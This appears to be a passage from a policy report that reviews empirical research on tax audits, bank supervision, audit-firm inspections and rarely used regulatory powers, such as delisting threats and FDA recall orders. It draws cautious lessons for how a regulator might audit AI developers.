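Firms in Uruguay responded to audit warnings but paid little attention to the probability of an audit. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. Some letters included how often the authority audited firms and how large the penalties were. In a separate part of the experiment, firms learned that they had either a 25% or a 50% chance of an audit.

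Letters with information about audits increased firms' tax payments, but firms with a 50% chance of being audited did not pay noticeably more than those with a 25% chance. Firms had also generally overestimated their chance of an audit, so accurate statistics should have reassured them and reduced compliance. Bergolo and colleagues conclude that the letters worked by causing fear, which made firms neglect the probability of an audit.

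The two experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. The Danish experiment compared a 50% chance of an audit with certainty, and people may treat certainty differently from any lower probability. Its subjects were also individual employees who only had to correct a form. Still, the Uruguayan result is a reason not to rely on the break-even audit rate from the inspection game as if firms calculated it precisely. An announcement could matter more than the exact rate, at least for small firms that rarely hear from the authority.

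The closest measurement of an existence effect comes from a California programme in which the state warns people with the largest unpaid tax debts that it will publish their names and may suspend their licences. Angaretis and Prohofsky used changes over time in how much someone had to owe to be included, and found that the warnings greatly improved payment but found no effect on the earnings people reported later. The state already knew what these people owed, so they couldn't escape detection, and they could avoid the sanction by paying. A threat to suspend a model might work the same way once a regulator has established a fault that the developer can fix.

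### How long the effect of an audit lasts

An audit also changes what people report afterwards. In Denmark, people audited in 2007 raised their reported net income the following year by 2,554 kroner more than people who were not audited. That was 45% of the average amount the audits had uncovered. About nine tenths of the increase came from income that only the taxpayer reported, where there was more underreporting to correct.

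In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) studied random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns, together with records of everyone who filed between 1999 and 2012. Audits raised the tax people reported for the next five years. This increase made up 60–65% of the total revenue from an audit, so each pound recovered directly was followed by roughly another £1.50 to £1.90. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour.

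The American results are less encouraging for income that only the taxpayer reports. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, studied random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, from 2006 to 2009. Tax payments rose substantially in the years after an audit, but the effect was short-lived where the IRS had no third-party reports. People whose incomes varied a lot soon returned to their old behaviour.

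An audit might have a temporary effect because it changes how likely people think they are to be audited. Suppose a taxpayer thinks the annual chance of an audit for people like her is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, so her estimated risk is 17.5%. After an audit, she should put the probability that the higher rate is correct at 86%, which raises her estimated risk to about 26%. Each year without an audit lowers her estimate, and after six such years it is roughly back to where it started.

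Advani and colleagues found that the effects of audits lasted longer for more stable sources of income, whereas the account above would lead us to expect similar effects on all kinds of self-reported income. They explain the difference by what the authority learns from an audit. If an audit establishes that someone receives £8,000 a year in rent, reporting £2,000 the next year would look suspicious, but someone whose business profits vary can soon claim a bad year. The American finding about variable incomes also fits this explanation, which implies that an audit has a benefit beyond that of a threat because it gives the authority information.

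The difference between stable and changing facts could matter a great deal to an AI regulator. If it audits how a developer protects its model weights or records incidents, the findings may still hold two years later, so a false report would be easy to spot. Test results for one model do much less to limit what the developer can claim about the next, which may have different abilities. The effect of auditing model tests would therefore fade quickly, and the regulator would need to check again at each major release.

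### Why some people comply less after an audit

In laboratory experiments, people often cheat more immediately after an audit, as DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2013) describe in *The Impact of Legal Enforcement*. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a shell would not land in the same place twice. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) discuss the effect and competing explanations for it in an overview of audit research.

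People may cheat more after an audit because they make the soldiers' mistake and think another audit is unlikely, even when the authority chooses at random every year. They may also want to recover the money the audit cost them. Or they may have learned that the auditor misses things, in which case cheating more is a reasonable response.

These explanations imply different patterns of compliance. If people misjudge the odds, compliance should fall immediately after any audit and then recover. If they want their money back, it should fall among those who had to pay. If they have learned that audits miss things, it should fall among those whose audits missed something, and stay low until a better audit changes their minds.

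In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm directly tested the effect of learning with a laboratory experiment that varied the share of undeclared income an audit detected. Effective audits raised later compliance and ineffective ones lowered it, so at least part of the bomb-crater effect can come from learning that an auditor is weak.

Evidence from real taxpayers doesn't suggest that recovering losses is their main motive. British taxpayers with errors in their returns complied more after an audit, when that motive should have made them comply less. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* shows a lasting rise in reported income after audits that an authority had targeted in the ordinary way, except when the authority assessed no additional income. This result fits learning quite well, although some of the taxpayers assessed no additional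 income were presumably honest and had nothing to change.

In the Danish audits, auditors contacted a taxpayer only if they thought, after examining the return, that they might find something. Most people with a clean result therefore never knew about the audit and couldn't learn that it had missed anything, an advantage few experiments share. If a team spends a month inside an AI company and overlooks a violation, the developer will know, and may then take more risks than if nobody had come.

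Kasper (2022) considers why laboratory and field results differ. Real taxpayers believe they can lower their chance of an audit by declaring more. In a standard experiment, the chance is the same whatever people declare, so it becomes an abstract number that they may judge badly. Measurements also understate the effect of audits, because people who already declare everything can't comply more after an audit, and people who declare nothing can't comply less after escaping one.

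In *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?*, the legal scholar Leandra Lederman (2018) reviewed the worry that enforcement destroys people's willingness to pay and concluded that audits generally deter evasion in the field.

Corporations are the main exception. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) combined IRS audit records with companies' financial statements and found that corporations avoided tax gradually more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. A simple misjudgement of the odds of an audit doesn't fit this gradual rise well, because its effect would be largest straight after the audit. DeBacker and colleagues attribute the pattern to firms planning strategically and updating their estimates of the audit risk. A company might, for example, take more risks while it thinks another audit is years away and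 become careful as the next one approaches.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because the IRS chose which corporations to audit and when. Other changes in a company could have both prompted the audit and affected its later tax planning. But the finding matches what the theory of limited inspections predicts for an inspectee that keeps count of inspections.

### What an audit earns, and the fall in American audit rates

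A tax authority that judges an audit only by the money it recovers directly will underestimate its value, because audits also lead people to pay more tax later. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated both effects for the United States in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*. They measured the direct revenue using internal cost records and enforcement logs for audits of returns from 2010 to 2014, and used random audits to measure how much more people paid later.

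On average, a dollar spent on audits brought in $2.17 directly. Audits of taxpayers between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income cost more, but they recovered enough additional tax to return $3.20 per dollar. Later deterrence added at least three times the direct revenue. With deterrence included, a dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of taxpayers yielded more than $12, compared with $5 for those with below-median incomes.

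The American ratio of later to direct revenue is higher than the British one, and the estimates come from different populations, so regulators elsewhere should not assume that either ratio applies to them. Both imply that more than half of an audit's revenue comes from changes in taxpayers' later behaviour. An AI regulator that counted only the violations its audits found would underestimate the effect of those audits, as a tax authority would if it counted only the money recovered.

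Auditing rich taxpayers brings a high return, even though high earners in the Minnesota experiment responded badly to a warning. Boning, Hendren and colleagues measured what happened after auditors had examined people's tax returns, and found that later deterrence was fairly similar across incomes. Well-advised people may be hard to deter with a warning but still change their behaviour once an auditor has seen their affairs in detail.

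According to Beer and colleagues, an average face-to-face audit in the United States costs $6,418 and an audit by post costs $564. By 2023 the IRS was conducting about 85% of its audits by post. Most studies of random audits concern face-to-face examinations, so their results may not apply to audits by post.

American audit rates fell by 40% between tax years 2010 and 2014. Boning, Hendren and colleagues used the fall to estimate the return on marginal audits, the ones the IRS gave up when it cut back. They found that these audits returned more per dollar spent than the average audit. Revenue per audit changed little as audit rates fell, while each additional audit cost less than average because of economies of scale.

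This evidence is useful on resources, but it doesn't measure the full effect of audit frequency. It shows what the missing audits would have earned from the people the IRS would have audited, but not whether everyone else noticed the lower rate and cheated more. A nationwide fall leaves few unaffected people for comparison, and many taxpayers may not have known about it. The best evidence on how people respond to different audit rates still comes from letters announcing audit chances of 25% to 100%, far above what most taxpayers normally face.

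### Effects on people nobody audited

General deterrence works only if others hear about enforcement. In *Heard it Through the Grapevine*, Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2018) traced how this news spreads through business relationships. They randomly assigned American firms to receive a visit from a revenue officer, a letter or neither. The firms were all at risk of failing to hand over payroll taxes and income tax withheld from employees.

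The main comparison after one quarter covers 12,172 firms. About 58% of the firms that the IRS left alone paid at least some of these taxes, according to the online appendix. A visit raised that share by 12.7 percentage points and a letter raised it by 3.4 points. Unvisited firms that shared a tax preparer with a visited firm also paid slightly more. Letters had no such effect on a preparer's other clients, but could still be a cheaper way to improve compliance.

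Subsidiaries of the visited firms paid slightly less tax, possibly because a corporate group with limited cash pays the tax an officer is asking about and delays other bills. Whatever the reason, regulators should look at the whole group when they judge whether enforcement has worked.

Firms can also learn about enforcement from the companies they trade with. Sellers and buyers in Uganda both report their transactions for value-added tax, so the tax authority can see when their reports disagree. In a randomised experiment, Almunia, Henning and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance*, chose pairs of sellers and buyers for enforcement letters. The treated pairs corrected 23.8% of the discrepancies between their reports, fourteen times the rate in the control group. Sellers made most of the corrections, even when only the buyers had received letters, so the buyers had evidently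 talked to them.

The effect in Uganda was much larger than in the American network, probably because the letters concerned specific discrepancies that the authority could already see. In both cases the people who passed on the news had a professional or business reason to do so. AI developers that use the same law firm or safety evaluator could similarly learn from each other's audits, even if the regulator published nothing.

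### Large firms with good advisers

The finding that applies best to AI is that outside information makes cheating harder. Developers write most of their own safety documentation, so their regulator is like a tax authority that relies on self-reported income. A cloud provider's record of how much computing power a developer used is more like an employer's report of a salary. With a few such records, a regulator could routinely check some of a developer's claims and save its audits for matters that only people inside the company know about, such as whether staff ignored a worrying test result.

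Leading AI developers may not respond to audits as strongly as most taxpayers do. DeBacker and colleagues (2018) found that sophisticated taxpayers responded less to enforcement. Minnesota's high earners and the American corporations also reacted in ways that a simple theory of deterrence wouldn't predict. None of these results is decisive alone, but all three concern the taxpayers most like a large company with good lawyers. The Uruguayan firms, which responded to the mention of audits alone, were small or medium-sized.

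We can't use the tax estimates to predict the size of the effect on AI developers. A tax authority can collect an unpaid bill years later with interest, but a late audit can't undo the harm from a dangerous model. Tax auditors also have fairly detailed rules for calculating what someone owes, while experts can disagree about whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough. If that uncertainty gives developers more room to negotiate with regulators, the Minnesota high earners may be a better guide to their behaviour than the Danish employees.

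AI regulators also won't be able to measure their own effects in the way tax authorities have. Before the Minnesota experiment, a statistician calculated that it needed about 1,600 warned taxpayers for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in tax paid. A randomized experiment on six developers could not come close to that statistical power. A regulator could instead randomly choose which duties or model releases to audit within each company and compare them with the unaudited ones. This would give only rough estimates, which would be misleading if developers moved effort from the unaudited duties to the audited ones.

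## Evidence from bank and audit-firm supervision

Bank supervisors can't run large randomised experiments on major banks, any more than an AI regulator can on six developers. But how closely they watch a bank sometimes depends on arbitrary factors, such as an office move or a size threshold in the law. Economists have used these to measure how supervision changes banks' behaviour.

Large banks resemble AI developers more than taxpayers do. In most countries a few large banks dominate the industry, and the same supervisors deal with them year after year. Supervisors have wide discretion, because they judge whether managers run a bank prudently as well as whether they follow specific rules. When a bank fails, depositors, taxpayers and other businesses bear much of the damage, so a bank left to itself takes too much risk. An AI developer likewise bears only part of the harm from a dangerous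 model.

The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, partly because most of the studies concern small banks. A bad loan also comes to light eventually, when the borrower stops paying, but a weak safety test may never be discovered.

### How supervisors examine a bank

American banks send their regulators a financial report every quarter, and examiners visit regularly to check it. As Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) explain in *Inconsistent Regulators*, the examiners read internal documents, review loans and meet the bank's managers. They then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), overall and on six points such as capital and management. The ratings are confidential, but a poor one can raise the bank's deposit insurance premium or delay a merger.

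When bank examiners find a problem, they most often issue a confidential notice called a "matter requiring attention". According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), these notices describe the problem in detail and generally require a timetable for fixing it. If the bank doesn't fix it in time, the regulator can issue a public order, impose a fine, or restrict the bank's growth, dividends and mergers. This escalation resembles the enforcement pyramid, except that other banks can't see the lower steps. A notice therefore probably affects mainly the bank that receives it.

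### An office move that left two supervisors

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly made home mortgages. In September 1983, the regional bank responsible for Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, which had a better airport. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. That left two field agents to supervise almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum.

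*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere under the same federal rules. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to make riskier investments in commercial property and construction. By the end of 1985, the district's thrifts had put about 7 percentage points more of their assets into such investments than they would have with normal supervision. They also grew 15–21% faster.

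The supervisors kept all their legal powers throughout, so those powers alone were not enough to restrain the thrifts as much as before. Examinations continued, but there were 28% fewer of them, and many lasted less than a day.

The thrifts' reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly compared with that of other thrifts, but only because of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, capital fell by about 1% of assets. A regulator that read only the thrifts' own reports would have thought they were becoming safer, and an AI regulator that relies on developers' own safety documents could make the same mistake.

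In early 1986 the other regional banks lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped. These examiners had no previous knowledge of the thrifts, so supervision can evidently work without a long relationship. It is unclear whether the examiners deterred the thrifts or corrected them, because the examinations also led to many enforcement actions and efforts to replace managers.

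Oil was important to parts of the district, and its price was falling after a steep rise in the 1970s, which could have affected lending regardless of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas with Missouri, which had similarly little oil but a different supervisor, and found the same increase in risk. They found no increase at similar commercial banks in the district, which had other supervisors. These checks make the study strong evidence that a severe loss of supervision increases risk-taking, but it can't show what a small cut would do.

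Supervisors also took longer to close thrifts that were beyond saving. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have had too little capital a year before they failed, and their failures cost the insurance fund at least 30 percentage points more as a share of assets. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. This figure is rougher than the others because it combines several estimates. A shortage of examiners can thus weaken a halt power as well as audits, because the regulator may learn too late that a halt is needed.

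### Twelve months or eighteen

American law also lets researchers test the effect of more ordinary differences in how often banks are examined. Examiners must visit most banks at least every 12 months but can wait 18 months if a bank is both healthy and small. For the healthiest banks, the cutoff for "small" was $250 million in assets from 1994 and $500 million from about 2007.

Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, compared healthy banks just above and just below the limit. These banks are much alike, so differences in their later results should come mainly from how often examiners visited. Banks just above the limit averaged 98 fewer days between examinations than those just below it. The table shows the estimated effect of shortening the interval by 100 days.

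| Measure | Average bank | Effect of examinations 100 days closer together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-performing loans, as a share of all loans | about 1% | −0.64 points |
| Loans written off, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | −0.09 points |
| Money set aside for loan losses, as a share of all loans | about 0.4% | −0.16 points |
| Return on equity | about 12% | +1.68 points |

Bad loans were still lower three years later, although the effect on profits had disappeared. A simple comparison of banks that examiners visited more and less often shows almost no benefit, because examiners visit risky banks more often.

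The effect on non-performing loans was surprisingly large for a visit about three months earlier. It was smaller, at 0.42 points, for nationally chartered banks, which only one agency examines. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Regulators had the same powers over both groups, so the difference comes from how often they examined the banks. Surprise can't explain it, because the law sets the timetable. However, each examination ends with a meeting at which regulators explain what the bank should fix, so banks examined more often also got more advice. The study can't separate the effect of this advice from deterrence. All the banks in the comparison already had good ratings, so regular examinations seem to have helped even banks that gave regulators little cause for concern, which is a reason for an AI regulator to audit developers it doesn't suspect.

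### Closer attention to the largest banks

Hirtle and colleagues studied how much time examiners spend on a bank. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides the country into twelve districts, with borders set under a 1913 law and unchanged since. In 2014 the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among the most important in one district but not in another.

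The five or so largest banks in each district received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity and risk would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched them with similar banks that ranked lower by size in other districts. The closely supervised banks had steadier earnings and 15–25% lower shares of non-performing loans, and the difference in risk was greatest during downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. This is evidence against the common worry that close supervision holds firms back, at least in banking.

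This evidence is weaker than that from the size limit. Being the leading bank in a region might bring loyal customers or less competition, which would also make a bank safer. The matching also excluded the largest American banks because they had no equivalents elsewhere.

Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which supervisory actions made the difference. They suggest that close supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, or spread good practice between banks. Neither explanation requires the bank to fear a penalty. Similarly, an AI developer's safety staff might find it easier to delay a release if they could say that the regulator would ask about it.

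Bank supervision in the United States is becoming lighter. Slides for a conference at Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) list fewer or narrower "horizontal" examinations, which cover the same subject at several banks, and higher thresholds for issuing a matter requiring attention. Supporters expect less duplication and more focus on each bank's particular risks. According to the slides, however, supervisors will lose comparisons that help them identify outliers early. An AI regulator would especially need such comparisons, because there are few agreed standards for how thoroughly a developer should test a model.

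### Surprise inspections and hidden losses

Banks sometimes lend a failing firm more money so that it can keep up payments on its old loans, which lets the bank avoid recording a loss. Economists call this zombie lending, and two studies measured whether inspections reduce it.

Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2019), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied surprise inspections between 2010 and 2017 of Italian mutual banks, which are small and lend locally. Each year the Bank of Italy excluded about half of these banks from inspection because they had passed its preliminary checks. Of the roughly 143 still eligible, it inspected 77. An unpublished computer rule and the number of available inspectors largely determined which banks it chose. The inspected and uninspected eligible banks were similar, so the selection was close to random.

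Within three months of an inspection, banks reported about 3.6% more bad loans. Total lending fell by about 2.3% but recovered after seven quarters. Compared with uninspected banks, inspected banks cut credit by about 66% to failing firms, whose loans they had just reclassified as bad, and lent more to healthy ones. Some cut was likely after the reclassification. Board members were more likely to leave, and banks hired more staff to monitor risk, which suggests the inspections changed how the banks worked as well as their accounts.

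The eligible banks all faced the threat of an inspection, so the difference between those that were inspected and those that were not comes from the inspections themselves. The study also shows that the threat had not stopped many mutual banks from hiding losses, even though the Bank of Italy inspected about a quarter of all mutual banks each year.

One likely reason is that banks usually faced only a light penalty when caught. Inspectors could impose fines and remove directors for violations of the law, but most often they only made the bank reclassify its loans. The bank then lost little more than the benefit of hiding its bad loans, and in the inspection game a penalty that small is not enough to deter it.

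Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, studied much larger banks. During Portugal's financial crisis, the authorities inspected the country's eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. A 2012 inspection covered loans to construction, real estate and closely linked businesses, and a 2013 inspection covered loans to firms in all sectors. The two inspections took 347 people 153,000 hours and cost perhaps €10 million. Inspectors read individual loan files and could question the borrowers.

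After the 2013 inspection, the inspected banks became about 4 percentage points less likely to give a zombie firm a new loan, a fall of one fifth. The banks only had to set aside more money for losses, which removed their main reason for keeping these firms in business. Nobody ordered them to stop lending to particular firms.

Bonfim and colleagues used the 2012 inspection to test whether banks were also trying to avoid trouble in future inspections. If so, the banks should have cut zombie lending in sectors that the inspectors had not yet examined. The inspected banks became 4.4 percentage points less likely to refinance zombie firms in construction and real estate, which the inspection covered, but their behaviour did not change noticeably in hotels and restaurants. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that the inspections worked by forcing banks to recognise losses and did not discipline them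 more generally.

Of these studies, this one tries most directly to separate correction from deterrence, but it isn't conclusive. The estimate for hotels and restaurants has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the effect there could have been more than half as large as in construction. The study also compares inspected banks with uninspected ones, so it would miss any deterrent effect if the inspections deterred every bank in Portugal equally.

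If AI developers react as these banks did, inspecting how a company protects its model weights will do little to improve how it tests for dangerous abilities, so a regulator would have to examine every area it cares about at least occasionally.

### Remote checks and announced reviews

Visits on this scale are too expensive to make often, so supervisors also review banks remotely. Demartis (2026) compared the two methods at large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024, using the money banks set aside for losses as a share of their commercial property lending. On-site inspections led to lasting increases in this share. Remote reviews reached more banks and raised the share immediately, but the effect soon faded. Supervisors presumably chose to inspect the banks that worried them most, so this comparison isolates the effect of inspections less well than the Italian one.

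Remote checks can still change how banks lend. Brazil's central bank uses software to find inconsistencies in the credit risks that banks report. In *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) found that when the central bank followed up on these inconsistencies, banks corrected their reports and tightened credit to weaker firms. They attribute the change in lending to the closer scrutiny, so their findings support deterrence more than the Portuguese findings do.

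When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its remote surveillance of some American banks, those banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and their market value fell by about 1% relative to their assets (Bisetti 2017, *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*). Shareholders apparently valued the surveillance because it saved them some of the work of monitoring the banks themselves.

Banks can prepare for a review if they know when it will take place. *Stressed Banks?* examined a large European Central Bank review of bank assets. It found that banks in the review reduced their riskier securities and their lending after the announcement, and that once the review was over, they bought riskier securities again but did not return to riskier loans. A bank can sell a security one month and buy a similar one the next, while a loan may last for years. AI developers might respond to announced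 audits in a similar way. A developer could tighten access to its model weights for the week of an audit and relax it afterwards, but it would be less likely to dismiss a security team it had just hired.

### Tough and lenient examiners

The effect of an inspection also depends on who carries it out. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the rotation in advance, so neither agency should systematically inspect a bank when it is in worse condition.

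Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave banks between 1996 and 2010. Although both applied identical rules, federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. AI evaluations also leave a lot of room for judgement, so two teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

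When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. Some of these changes began as the federal examiners' turn approached. Agarwal and colleagues consider these early changes partly window-dressing, but they show that banks responded to examinations they expected as well as to those that had taken place.

States with especially lenient examiners had more bank failures. This doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, because a weak local economy could cause both. Local unemployment was the best predictor of leniency. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of working for them later.

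A government that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue might likewise hesitate to find fault with them. Local knowledge is still useful, and the Bank of Italy uses it without leaving local staff in control. Passalacqua and colleagues write that a typical team has three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office, and that its head can't come from the local office.

Agarwal and colleagues found that bank supervision became considerably more lenient when federal and state examiners began taking turns instead of both examining banks in every period, so alternating did not combine the two agencies' strengths. If a regulator shares AI audits with another agency to save staff, the more lenient agency might undo some of its work.

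### Auditors that inspectors could not visit

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its mandate includes foreign auditors, but some foreign governments have refused to let it inspect auditors in their countries. Congress responded with a law under which those auditors' clients could be delisted.

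Because of these refusals, researchers can compare auditors who have the same duties towards American investors but differ in whether an inspector can visit them. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection did better work, on measures that included whether they warned that a client might not survive and whether they reported weak internal controls. The difference appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

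Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring an existence effect, because it isolates the effect of being open to inspection. But the board had already inspected some of the auditors open to inspection, so the result combines the effect of the threat with the effect of past inspections. Governments also chose whether to allow access, so countries that refused may differ from the others in ways that affect audits.

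Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, tried to separate the effect of inspection from the effect of the threat of inspection. They studied foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for clients not listed in the United States. All the auditors were registered with the board. An auditor's first inspection improved its work for these clients beyond any effect of the threat. Like the Italian banks, the auditors changed their behaviour after an inspection they already knew could happen.

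The inspectors had no authority over audits of these clients, so the auditors must have changed how they worked in general. In Portugal, by contrast, banks seem to have changed only the lending that inspectors had examined. An audit firm uses the same training and procedures for many clients, while a bank can easily treat loans to builders and loans to hotels differently. An inspection of an AI developer may therefore have wider effects if it examines a process the company uses for all its models, such as how it decides that a model is safe to release, than if it looks for faults in one model.

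Inspections can also make a company's reports more believable. The board's inspections began to affect companies at different times, depending on their auditors and financial year-ends. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used these differences and found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings once the inspections had begun. This response measures investors' trust, which could rise even if audits did not improve.

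Illinois's annual audits of large AI developers will begin in 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors will have the same reason to be lenient as auditors of company accounts. The evidence from accounting suggests that their work would be better if a public body had the right to inspect it, and would improve further once inspections began.

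## Powers that regulators held and almost never used

A power may go unused because it deters every violation, or because nobody wanted to break the rule in the first place. It may also go unused when nobody believes the regulator would use it. The number of uses doesn't show which explanation is right, so the fact that a regulator has never ordered a halt isn't evidence of success or failure.

The studies of company auditors avoided this problem by comparing auditors whom inspectors could visit with those they could not. Most reserve powers cover a whole industry, so there is no comparison group, and researchers have to look at particular episodes instead.

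### What would tell a working threat from an empty one

If firms resisted a demand for years and gave way soon after the legislature created a power to enforce it, the new power probably contributed. How a firm behaves when the regulator invokes the power by name, for instance in a formal notice, is usually stronger evidence of the power's effect, because the notice reaches one firm on a known day. The regulator's response to violations it knew about also matters. Firms that believe a threat should commit few violations, and a regulator that ignores violations gives firms a reason to stop believing it.

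Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that developers believe a regulator would use its halt power. Ten years without a halt fit belief and disbelief equally well, so they should not change the observer's estimate. Suppose the regulator then mentions its halt power in a letter and the developer complies. If developers would comply 90% of the time when they believed the threat and 30% of the time when they didn't, the probability that they believe it rises from 50% to 75%. If a developer instead openly defies the regulator and nothing happens, and the chance of seeing this is 5% when developers believe the threat and 50% when they don't, the probability falls from 50% to 9%.

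The percentages are invented, but the asymmetry has a general reason. A firm can have many motives for complying, such as fear of bad publicity or lawsuits, but few for defying a threat it takes seriously.

### The threat to delist Chinese companies

For more than a decade, China was among the countries that kept out inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, according to Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022). In December 2020 Congress passed the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2020), which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the board found for three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing it from inspecting the company's auditor.

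The board made its first finding against China in December 2021. It signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities on 26 August 2022, twenty months after the law passed, and its staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, according to the National Law Review. They inspected seven audits, according to DLA Piper (2022), and took testimony in two investigations. On 15 December 2022 the board decided it had complete access and withdrew its finding.

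The SEC did not ban any Chinese companies during this episode. Skadden's *SEC Adopts Final Amendments* (2021) put the earliest possible ban in 2024, and China gave way well before then.

The timing is good evidence that the law worked. The board credited Congress in its *FACT SHEET* (2022), though it had an interest in praising a law that gave it more leverage. China also had its own reasons to agree, since its companies wanted American capital. And two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made access easier to grant by removing some of the audits that Beijing least wanted foreigners to read. That would still be an effect of the law if the companies left because of it, but the threat would have secured less access than the board's announcement suggested.

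The law also left the SEC no choice once the board had made its findings. Most severe threats are hard to believe because the regulator can decide not to carry them out. Delisting Chinese companies would have hurt the American investors who owned their shares, so a regulator with a choice might well have backed down, as the reluctant regulator does in the reputation models.

The board still had some discretion in its findings. It had to judge whether its access was complete, and a board that feared the consequences could have settled for less. When a penalty is automatic, a regulator that wants to back down is therefore tempted to soften the findings that trigger the penalty, since it can't waive the penalty itself. Inspecting real audits before deciding, as the board did, makes a lenient finding harder to defend.

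Congress kept up the pressure after China gave way, cutting the period from three years to two in the same month, as the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains. An SEC official's *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) stressed that the board would need the same access in 2023 and beyond. If China had expected the threat to lapse after one good year, it could have granted access for that year and then withdrawn it.

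### Food recalls after a formal notice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, gained the power to order food recalls in January 2011. Before then it generally had to persuade the manufacturer or go to court, except for infant formula. To order a recall, the agency must first find a reasonable probability that the food is contaminated or mislabelled and that it will cause serious harm or death. It then sends a formal notice giving the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the agency can order it to stop distribution immediately, must offer a hearing within two days, and can then order the recall.

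The FDA reports its use of the power to Congress. Its reports for fiscal years 2011 to 2022 and for 2024 record three companies that received a formal notice.

| Company | Product | Date of notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasel | Pet treats with salmonella | 13 February 2013 | Company announced a recall on 19 February |
| USPlabs | Supplements linked to liver damage | 6 November 2013 | Company recalled them on 9 November |
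| Triangle Pharmanaturals | Kratom, a herbal product, with salmonella | 2018 | No recall; the FDA ordered one in April 2018 |

The order against Triangle was the first, as the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* records. It was still the only one in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Response* (2026).

Kasel is the clearest success. It had recalled some lots in 2012 but refused to recall everything it had made over five months, even though every finished product inspectors tested contained salmonella. The FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013) describes a notice that gave the company two business days to say what it would do. Six days after the notice, Kasel announced the recall it had refused. In Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall*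 (2013), an FDA spokesperson attributed the recall to the notice. Her account is believable because little else is known to have changed that week.

The USPlabs case is harder to interpret. The company recalled its supplements three days after the notice, but it had received a warning letter nearly four weeks earlier. By then investigators had also identified 97 people with hepatitis, 72 of whom had reported taking a product from the same brand, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015). One person had died, and the company had lawsuits to fear as well as the FDA.

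Two recalls after three notices is a high success rate, though the agency presumably sends notices when its evidence is strongest. Companies reported 1,557 food recalls between October 2012 and May 2015, but the FDA sent only two formal notices in that period. Companies may have made the other recalls because they knew the FDA could order them, or they may have made them anyway.

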